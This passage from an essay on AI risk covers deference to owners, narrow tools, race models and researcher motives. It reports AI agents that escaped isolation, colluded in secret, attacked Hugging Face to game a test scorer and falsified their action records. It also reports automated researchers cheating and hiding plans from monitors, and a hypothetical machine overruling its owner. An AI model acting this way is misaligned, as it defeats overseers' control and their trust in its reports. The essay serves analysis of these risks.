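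This assumes the owner judges correctly. If the owner decides wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 40%. More generally, the machine in this example defers only while the owner is less likely to be wrong than the machine is. Once it is 99% sure a plan is good, it will overrule an owner who makes a mistake one time in fifty. A machine much smarter than its owner could often be that sure.

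Overruling the owner would do no harm if the machine's decisions really were better. But if it started with bad assumptions about human preferences, it could become confident and wrong, and the off switch would no longer help. Developers also don't know how to put this goal into a neural network. An uncertain machine would also be less useful, because it would stop to ask questions and annoy people who bought it to save time, but that drawback looks modest by comparison.

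### Narrow tools and built-in care

Another option is to limit what a system can do. Bengio and colleagues mention restricting its knowledge to one field, limiting its actions, and letting it plan only a short way ahead. This is the easiest proposal to believe, because people already use narrow tools. There is almost no reason to expect a program that predicts the shapes of proteins to seek power.

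Narrow AI tools don't show that superintelligence could be safe, because they aren't superintelligent. They do suggest that people could get some of the benefits of superintelligence without building it. How much people would give up depends on how many valuable jobs span several fields. In those jobs, somebody has to combine the tools' output, and customers who want a machine to do that will again want a general agent.

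Hinton's proposal gives up the least. He has pointed out that a baby gets its way with a far more capable mother because she cares about it, and has suggested building something like a maternal instinct into AI. He still considers the danger serious. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, "doesn't seem unreasonable".

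A superintelligence that cared about people could do any job an agent can do, so making it care might barely reduce its usefulness. But a mother also overrules her baby whenever she thinks it is wrong, and people looked after in this way might be safe but would have lost control of the system. Their welfare would then depend on whether its care was real and whether it understood what was good for them. Hinton has described an aim worth giving a machine, but nobody has a reliable way to instill it.

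### Why companies would build agents anyway

The usual objection to the less agentic designs is that customers want agents, which can be far cheaper than human workers. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an AI agent doing safety research cost roughly $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. A company using a system that only gave advice would still have to pay the human.

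Developers also use the AI systems they build. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If those 17 are right, public demand for safer products might have little influence on the most dangerous systems.

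There may also be a trade-off between performance and safety when AI agents work together. Anthropic researchers found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, so a buyer who measured only effectiveness would choose the team.

Demand can change, however. Buyers don't want their suppliers' agents to break into other companies, and a developer can sell an agent together with a guardrail. Laws and liability can also change which product is cheaper. The objection does show that a safe design could lose in the market, in which case the danger would depend on how AI is built but still be hard to avoid in practice.

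### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models, operating under reduced safeguards, could exploit software flaws. The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally.

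OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days at the company. Two were staff members of METR, which measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

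By mistake, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete, so they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. METR concluded that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Some ran experiments to get information for the group that could have made them fail their own task. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small-scale falsifications.

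This incident is some of the best evidence so far for part of the instrumental convergence argument. The agents' goal was to pass a test, but they secretly cooperated, hid evidence and broke into another company because those things looked useful for passing it. The incident doesn't show that any of them wanted power beyond the test or would have resisted shutdown, or that every design would behave this way. OpenAI had chosen the training methods and the reduced safeguards, and impossible tasks had got into the test by accident. The incident therefore supports the claim that present methods are dangerous much more strongly than the claim that all superintelligence would be.

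METR's conclusions have limits. The investigators looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, and the earlier incidents in training were outside their scope. They had so many transcripts that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

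OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If true, this is reassuring about those products, but less so about the laboratory, where the most capable models appear first. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on. The expectation that small failures will teach developers how to prevent large ones depends on developers noticing the small ones.

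One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". It does seem to me to be a major warning shot. But saying it might be the last is a forecast about how quickly AI systems will learn to hide such attacks, and we can't establish that forecast from an attack that people discovered within days.

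Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic found no single root cause, and its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It found that biased reasoning had decreased across successive production models, which it tentatively attributed to changes in training. It has since added a test in which the model can complete the task only by going outside its permitted scope.

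Similar failures at two companies suggest that their shared training methods may be the cause, though two cases are not many. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to examine future incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

### Faults that researchers could correct

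The best recent evidence in the other direction is a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They used AI agents as safety researchers and gave them ten common faults to fix, including deception, power-seeking, exploiting flaws in a scoring rule, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way of training the faulty model and wrote the method down before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator for a score. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read each other's results.

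The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that rose from 0.5 to 0.8 would have closed 60% of the gap. For each fault, Chen and colleagues combined the shares from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. A method that closed none of the gap on one test therefore scored zero overall.

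The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

That comparison makes the agents look better than they were. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to come up with ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck pushes it upwards. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the results as directly comparable.

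The faulty models in the main experiment also had only 2 to 7 billion parameters. A second experiment more directly tested whether people can use a system they trust to correct a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This is impressive for so little time, but the two models were only two points apart on an index of general ability (156 and 158), and a superintelligence would be much further ahead of whatever was correcting it.

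The corrections may also have reduced general ability. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged it, but their check could detect only large losses. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, though even these drops were within the statistical margin.

Monitors caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that others might. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had put a good deal of effort into avoiding it.

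I think the two cases together show that developers can often correct a fault once they have a good test for it. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research where success is hard to judge, and that automated correction could fail on unknown or rare faults. This possibility isn't remote, since Anthropic's own checks missed the misalignment behind its cybersecurity incidents. A superintelligence that hid its aims would be the extreme case, and we can learn little about it from fixing ten visible faults.

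### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts, which Grace founded, has surveyed researchers about these risks since 2016. The 2,778 respondents to its 2023 survey had all published in leading AI conferences or journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on which question they were asked, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

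One version asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to complaints about the survey's framing by noting that it used four questions about such outcomes, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The 10% came from a question about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI. That can't be more likely than the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, so the wording (or the difference between the groups who answered) was enough to double the median. The figures are much stronger evidence that most researchers don't think the risk is negligible than they are for any particular percentage.

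AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the detailed results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median answer to the general question had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

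Only about one in ten of the researchers invited replied, and people who worry about AI may be more eager to answer questions about it. The 2023 team found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but within each group, those who replied may still have held different views from those who didn't. If those who didn't reply in 2024 were only half as likely as those who did to give a 10% chance or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28% instead of 51%, which is still a lot of experts.

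Self-selection can have much larger effects than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a version of the 2023 question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but the mean was probably so high mainly because people who go to a talk about extinction are already worried about it.

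The 2024 sample also had too few people from frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. This matters because, in the 25 interviews from 2025, academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI.

Most of the survey's respondents also seem to think that people could build machines that outperform them and survive. They gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Someone who thought all such machines would be fatal should give catastrophe nearly the same probability as their arrival, but the median for catastrophe, with no deadline, was 10%. I wouldn't divide one figure by the other, because they come from separate questions and the 50% date moved to 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Portfolio also reports that 72% wanted more safety research, which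 makes sense if they think the danger depends on how people build AI. They disagreed about speed, with 34% favouring faster development over the next five years, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace.

These answers all predate the attack on Hugging Face, and some prominent researchers have sounded more alarmed since. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, and 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while another 33% found it somewhat plausible (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). The poll can't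 show whether the summer's incidents changed researchers' minds, because its sample was small and it asked a different question.

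## Curiosity as a reason to keep building

About half of the AI researchers who answered the 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, yet far less than half the field has stopped work. Curiosity is one explanation. On this view, researchers find solving a hard problem rewarding in itself, so they solve it first and think later about what people will do with the solution. Warnings have little effect on them because the warnings concern a question they have put off. Work could continue even if most researchers were not like this. If 99% of ten thousand researchers stopped out of caution, the hundred least inclined to stop would remain.

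### The hydrogen bomb

The best-known statement of this view comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer's sworn testimony in April 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, was holding a hearing on whether to trust him with secrets. One accusation was that he had obstructed work on the hydrogen bomb, which can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. Oppenheimer testified that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about its use only after the technical success. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, which he thought nobody had opposed making. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints much of the transcript.

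Oppenheimer was explaining a change of mind. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked a committee of scientists he chaired whether to develop the hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. All eight members present advised against it, though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success. Two of them, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer and five others signed a separate statement. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he conceded under cross-examination that this statement said a super bomb "should never be produced" and opposed the whole programme, not just a rushed one.

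Calculations then suggested that the 1949 design would either fail or use up too many atomic bombs. In June 1951 the Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, brought the leading weapons scientists together at Princeton for two days, and the physicist Edward Teller presented a new approach. Dean testified that everyone left enthusiastic, including Oppenheimer. Within four days Dean had committed the Commission to a new plant that it had no money for. The United States exploded the device in November 1952. Oppenheimer called the 1949 design "a tortured thing" and said this had made it possible to argue that the country shouldn't want the bomb even if it could have it. He said the 1951 design was so sweet technically that nobody could argue about that.

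The order of events weakens the case that curiosity overrode a known danger here. President Truman ordered the programme to go ahead in January 1950, about seventeen months before the Princeton meeting. Oppenheimer's committee never questioned the decision again and only advised on how to carry it out. Polenberg notes that Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, put aside his reservations about joining the work only after the Korean War broke out in June 1950, when there was still no sweet design. For more than a year, the government kept the project going on an idea that Oppenheimer thought "looked sour".

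Oppenheimer also had a strategic reason for changing his mind. He told the hearing that if the committee had known in 1949 what he knew later, it would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of Soviet hands. A design that was easier for the United States to build was also easier for the Soviet Union, so the same discovery made the bomb more attractive and a Soviet bomb more likely. We can't tell from his testimony how much each effect influenced him. He was also defending himself against a charge of obstruction, which gave him a reason to describe himself as enthusiastic, and he admitted that other members of the committee might not agree with him.

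Teller is a better example of a scientist who couldn't leave a problem alone. Bethe testified that during the war Teller refused to do the work the theoretical division had agreed on, and pursued his own ideas until the laboratory gave him a separate group. Oppenheimer doubted that the United States would have had the hydrogen bomb by 1954 without the good ideas of 1951, and he named Teller as the principal inventor. Teller's fixation therefore probably led to the weapon being built sooner, although he needed a government that wanted it.

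### "You cannot stop such a thing"

Oppenheimer had made an even stronger claim on 2 November 1945, in a speech to his former colleagues at Los Alamos that the laboratory's magazine reprinted in 2023 as *Farewell, Los Alamos*. He went through the reasons people had given for working on the atomic bomb. They had feared that the enemy would get it first. Some had been curious and some had wanted adventure. Others thought people should know what was possible so they could deal with it, or that the United States was the safest place to develop such a weapon. He said he believed all these reasons, but that the real one was "an organic necessity", and that "if you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing."

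The claim that scientists can't stop is close to true by definition. Oppenheimer also said that nobody can be a scientist without believing that it is good to learn. If a person who stops no longer counts as a scientist, then scientists can't stop, but we can't predict from this what any particular person will do.

He also seems to have meant that scientists can't stop finding things out, which is different from building weapons. Later in the same speech he suggested an interim agreement between nations, with a joint atomic energy commission, exchanges of scientists and a rule "that no bombs be made". He evidently thought governments could stop making bombs while research continued.

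Oppenheimer didn't think the project had taught its scientists much about nature. He told them he didn't feel any of them had learned very much "in a deep sense". Two weeks later, in a talk published as *Atomic Weapons* (1946), he said the work had involved "little of fundamental discovery". The motive that kept people at Los Alamos was therefore more like the satisfaction of getting a difficult machine to run than curiosity about how the universe works.

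### Hinton's answer and his regret

*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, describes a conversation between Bostrom and Hinton at the Royal Society in London. Hinton said he didn't expect AI to be achieved before 2070 and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

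The danger Hinton named here was misuse by governments, and he put it at least 55 years away, when he would have been over 120. Few people give up work they love because of something so distant, though people quote this remark as a confession that known danger doesn't stop research. Hinton had also noticed the control problem. When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control an AI, he said that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

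In May 2023, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI, and he told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He consoled himself with what he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. After winning the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, he said his regret didn't involve guilt. He would do the same again in the same circumstances, but he worried that the result might be systems more intelligent than people that eventually take control.

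So Hinton's curiosity outweighed a danger he thought was remote, and he left his job when he came to think it was near. His example doesn't show that scientists will carry on whatever they believe about the risk. But he gave up much less by leaving at 75, with a famous career behind him, than a researcher of 30 would.

### What people call curiosity

People tend to call several different motives for doing research curiosity. The purest is the pleasure of solving problems. That pleasure depends on how hard and elegant the problem is and has little to do with whether the answer is dangerous, so a safer problem could in principle be just as enjoyable.

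Unlike curiosity, the desire for prestige isn't satisfied when a colleague finds the answer, because scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. The wish to be first, which scientists call priority, is a form of competition between individuals, and it would survive in a field with no companies or armies. It also gives researchers a reason to publish their methods, which helps everyone else use them.

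Large projects also divide the work so finely that most people do only a small part of it. During the Second World War, thousands of workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee helped to enrich uranium without knowing that it was for a bomb. AI engineers do know about the danger, since their own employers publish warnings. But someone who makes a training program run 5% faster may reasonably feel that he has very little to do with human extinction. Suppose that 2,000 people share equal responsibility for a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Each person's share is still 400,000 expected deaths. This calculation assumes that the work wouldn't happen without them, and people who think AI development is inevitable believe that it would.

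Finally, researchers may believe that other people decide how to use their work. Oppenheimer expressed this view in 1945, when he said it was good to give mankind the greatest possible power to control the world and let it act according to its own values. By 1954 he was less sure that developing a weapon could be kept separate from committing to use it. When the chairman of his security hearing asked whether he distinguished between the two, he replied that there was a sharp distinction "but in fact we have not made it". He said his moral objections to the hydrogen bomb had become strong when he realised that the United States would tend to use any weapon it had.

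Some AI researchers have tried to decide in advance how their work will be used. According to Khatchadourian, when Google bought the AI company DeepMind, DeepMind insisted that nobody use its work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board oversee the research as it approached its goal. Researchers have the most influence before a sale closes, but afterwards such conditions last only as long as the owner is willing to keep them.

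Waiting until a technology works before debating what to do with it is much more dangerous with superintelligence than it was with bombs. A government can store a bomb for years while it debates whether to use it, but if a superintelligence escaped when its makers first ran it, they would have no time for that debate. The habit does much less harm with systems that people can reliably switch off, and most researchers have encountered only AI systems of that kind so far.

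### What scientists will give up

Famous physicists are a small and unusual sample, and they were describing their own motives. Economists have tried to get better evidence by looking at how much pay scientists will give up to do science. In 2004 Scott Stern studied postdoctoral biologists who had each received several job offers. He compared offers made to the same person, because the most able scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money, which hides the trade-off. He found that jobs with more scope for doing science tended to pay less, so on average scientists do give up pay for the chance to do it.

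Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in how freely they could publish. Someone who would take $100,000 at a firm that allowed publishing but wanted $120,000 at one that didn't would need a 20% premium to give it up. The premiums varied widely. A significant share of the scientists cared little about publishing, and some seemed to find it a burden. More able scientists tended to want a larger premium, so a firm that saves money by hiring people who don't mind secrecy may get weaker researchers.

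The same two economists studied over 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering for *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014). Some were unwilling to give up publishing, but others were willing to.

Scientists with different motives also tend to prefer different employers. *A taste for science* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred jobs in industry had a weaker "taste for science" than those who wanted to be academics, and cared more about salary and access to resources. Companies build the frontier models, so the people building them may be less driven by curiosity than university researchers. This evidence isn't strong, because a very curious AI researcher may want access to resources more than anything else. Preferences can also change. In a survey of PhD students at 39 American research universities, reported by Inside Higher Ed, the vast majority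 started out interested in an academic career, but the share fell to 55% over time.

None of these studies measures curiosity directly. Sauermann and Roach found that people value publishing for different reasons, which can include career prospects and future funding as well as a wish to advance science. People answering questions about hypothetical salaries also don't give up any real money. More importantly, the studies weren't about frontier AI or dangerous work of any kind. A biologist's willingness to take a pay cut in order to publish doesn't show that she would risk everyone's lives for science.

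Money may matter more than curiosity to some AI workers. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen recalls a party where he met a senior person at a well-known AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. When Nielsen asked why they worked there, the person answered, "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". This is one anonymous remark, though Nielsen says he has had less stark versions of the same conversation several times. Someone who answers like that isn't driven by irresistible curiosity and might well leave for a safer job with the same salary.

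### People who stopped

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their attempt, and he left the project. He continued his scientific career, turning to the medical uses of radiation. He also campaigned against nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for that work.

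Rotblat's colleagues who stayed are better evidence for the power of curiosity. Germany, the rival they had been racing, surrendered in May 1945, but they kept working until the test in July. In a short memoir, Rotblat wrote that their most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan, or worried about their careers. This fits Oppenheimer's 1945 speech, in which he said that fear of the enemy had worn off somewhat once victory looked certain.

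This is probably the best historical evidence that curiosity can keep people working on a dangerous project after their original reason for joining has gone. But the United States was still at war with Japan, and the army was still funding and directing the laboratory, so it is unclear from this case whether curiosity would have been enough without the army.

Some AI researchers have also left their jobs over safety. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left a few weeks later. He said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and then joined Anthropic, which also builds frontier models.

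These cases show that researchers can stop, but they don't show that resignations slow a company down. People who resign over safety are likely to be among the most cautious employees, so their departure can leave the staff less cautious. Leike's move shows that a researcher can object strongly to one developer without giving up on frontier AI.

It may be easier to redirect curious people than to get them to stop. Bengio spent decades making neural networks more capable and now works mainly on making AI safe, which gives him plenty of hard problems. Chen and colleagues studied automated researchers working on ten faults that a curious person could find as absorbing as a new way to raise test scores. Redirection has limits, though. Teller's managers had urgent and difficult physics for him to do, but he still went back to his own bomb. Safety research can also speed up the work it is meant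 to make safer. Training on human feedback made language models better behaved but also much more useful as products.

### Cheap ideas and expensive models

Curiosity has often led researchers to develop ideas that nobody else wanted to fund. Khatchadourian recounts how researchers struggled with neural networks for decades on hardware that was too weak, until large datasets and cheap video-game processors arrived. In 2012, when a few stubborn people with a small budget could still move the whole field, Hinton and two of his students trained a record-breaking image-recognition network on two such processors.

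Training a frontier model, however, costs more than most professors could raise. The network of 100 billion parameters needed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If a modern chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, one chip would need about 475 years to finish the training, and renting enough chips to do it quickly would cost about $8 million. A run using a hundred times as much computation would cost over $800 million, before salaries or failed experiments.

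Google bought DeepMind, reportedly for half a billion dollars, weeks after the company published results from a system that had taught itself to play seven Atari games. Curiosity may have driven DeepMind's founders, and perhaps Google's too, but people who spend that much usually want something other than an answer to an interesting question. Bostrom points out that even a 1% improvement to a program that recommends books on Amazon is worth a lot, so each improvement pays for the search for another.

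Governments sometimes spend billions on curiosity alone, most obviously on telescopes and particle accelerators, but they also cancel such projects. In 1993 the United States Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. Many physicists badly wanted the results, but they couldn't finish the machine themselves.

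Better algorithms could eventually reduce this dependence on money. If algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, the $800 million run would cost about $800,000 after ten years. A small group of curious people could then pay for it without an investor or a government. But they would only match a ten-year-old model, while richer developers used the same algorithms on far larger machines.

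Curiosity explains much about where the ideas behind AI came from and something about why worried researchers stay in their jobs. It doesn't explain why investors and governments pay for the data centres. If that funding stopped, AI researchers would be just as curious, but they would have to work on problems that need less computing power.

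## How competition between developers wears away caution

Investors in frontier AI expect a return, and its size depends partly on which developer finishes first. Suppose two companies have each trained a new model and plan to spend three months testing it for dangerous behaviour. One realises that it could release first by testing for only two months. The other expects this and plans to test for only one month. Neither company has learned anything new about the danger, and both may still think three months would be right, but each would rather take a little more risk than come second. Rivalry can therefore lead developers to accept risks they know about, even if nobody decides that safety is unimportant.

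### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

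A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If both take every precaution, A wins safely, which is worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B. But B could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.7, and a 70% chance of success is worth more to B than 0.5. A then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, B cuts further, and so on. B can win only if its safety is at least 0.3 below A's. Once A's safety has fallen to 0.6, B would have to drop to 0.3 to win, for an expected value of 0.3. Letting A win is also worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B, so B has no reason to cut further.

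A wins, as it would have if neither team had cut anything, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 40%. A's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.6, and B's from 0.5 to 0.3.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead but an enmity of 1, A's safety would have fallen to 0.3. With a lead of 0.5 and the original enmity, A could have taken every precaution. This pattern fits Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to no longer promise a pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

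The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the risk here because a team's recklessness causes a disaster only if that team wins. One of five equally matched teams would win only a fifth of the time, so its cutting corners is less likely to cause a disaster than if it were one of two. Lower enmity reduces the risk because losing matters less. A higher µ also reduces it because skill then has more influence on who wins, so a team gains less by cutting corners.

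The surprising result is that information about the teams' strength makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose if it plays safe, so it has little to lose by gambling. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to gamble to stay in front. Teams that don't know their own strength or their rivals' have neither reason to gamble.

More teams can make the race safer, however, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

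The finding about information also depends on the teams choosing their safety level only once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slow pace, probably because a firm is more willing to hold back if it can see its rival doing the same. Secrecy therefore isn't a reliable way to make a race safer. Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, which supports the earlier point that people have less reason to race the more certain they are of the danger.

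All the teams in the original model would gain from an agreement they could trust. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's expected payoff before anyone knows who will lead. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, that payoff is 0.75 times the expected safety. At that stage, both teams therefore benefit from anything that makes the winner safer, although a team that later learns it is behind will be tempted to break the agreement.

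### What racing does to scientific work

Armstrong and colleagues worked out what rational teams would do, but real people may behave differently. Some of the best evidence about real races comes from structural biology, where scientists compete to be the first to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on objective measures of quality, such as the finest detail the experiment could detect.

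In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They used facts that scientists would have known beforehand, such as which organism a protein came from, to predict how often other papers would cite each structure. They called this prediction the structure's potential, and compared structures at the 90th percentile with those at the 10th.

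Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other on the high-potential structures, which mattered most to other scientists, though such races were uncommon (roughly 10% of cases, against 6% for the others). Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein took the size and complexity of the structures into account, in case important proteins are harder to work on, and the estimated drop in quality shrank by only about 10%. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to map many different proteins and which care less about publishing first. Quality also fell as potential rose in these groups, but less steeply. The difference between the two kinds of researcher suggests that competition lowered the quality of high-potential structures by about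 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work on them by more than four months. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive also worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

The most direct comparison is less convincing. Structures that had actually been in a race took about five months less than the others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein argue that this comparison misses most of the effect, because scientists react to the races they fear and the archive records only the races that happened. That's reasonable, but it means the claim that competition lowers quality depends on their indirect comparisons.

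The scientists were competing for a fairly small prize. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations, so the losers still got most of the attention. If that is enough to make careful people rush, AI developers who expect a much larger prize may rush more. In biology, however, other teams later redid many of the poor structures and recovered most of the lost quality, at a cost that Hill and Stein put at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can also replace a faulty product, but couldn't undo a permanent loss of control.

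### People playing at AI races

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the idea more directly. They paired up 338 people online, each running an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, and whoever had gone further won 100 units. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds they had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

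Always playing Safe would be worth 59 units in a race of average length, nine rounds, against someone who also always plays Safe. Always playing Unsafe against the same opponent would be worth about 109 units in the 10% group but only about 12 in the 90% group. Even in the 90% group, people often chose Unsafe.

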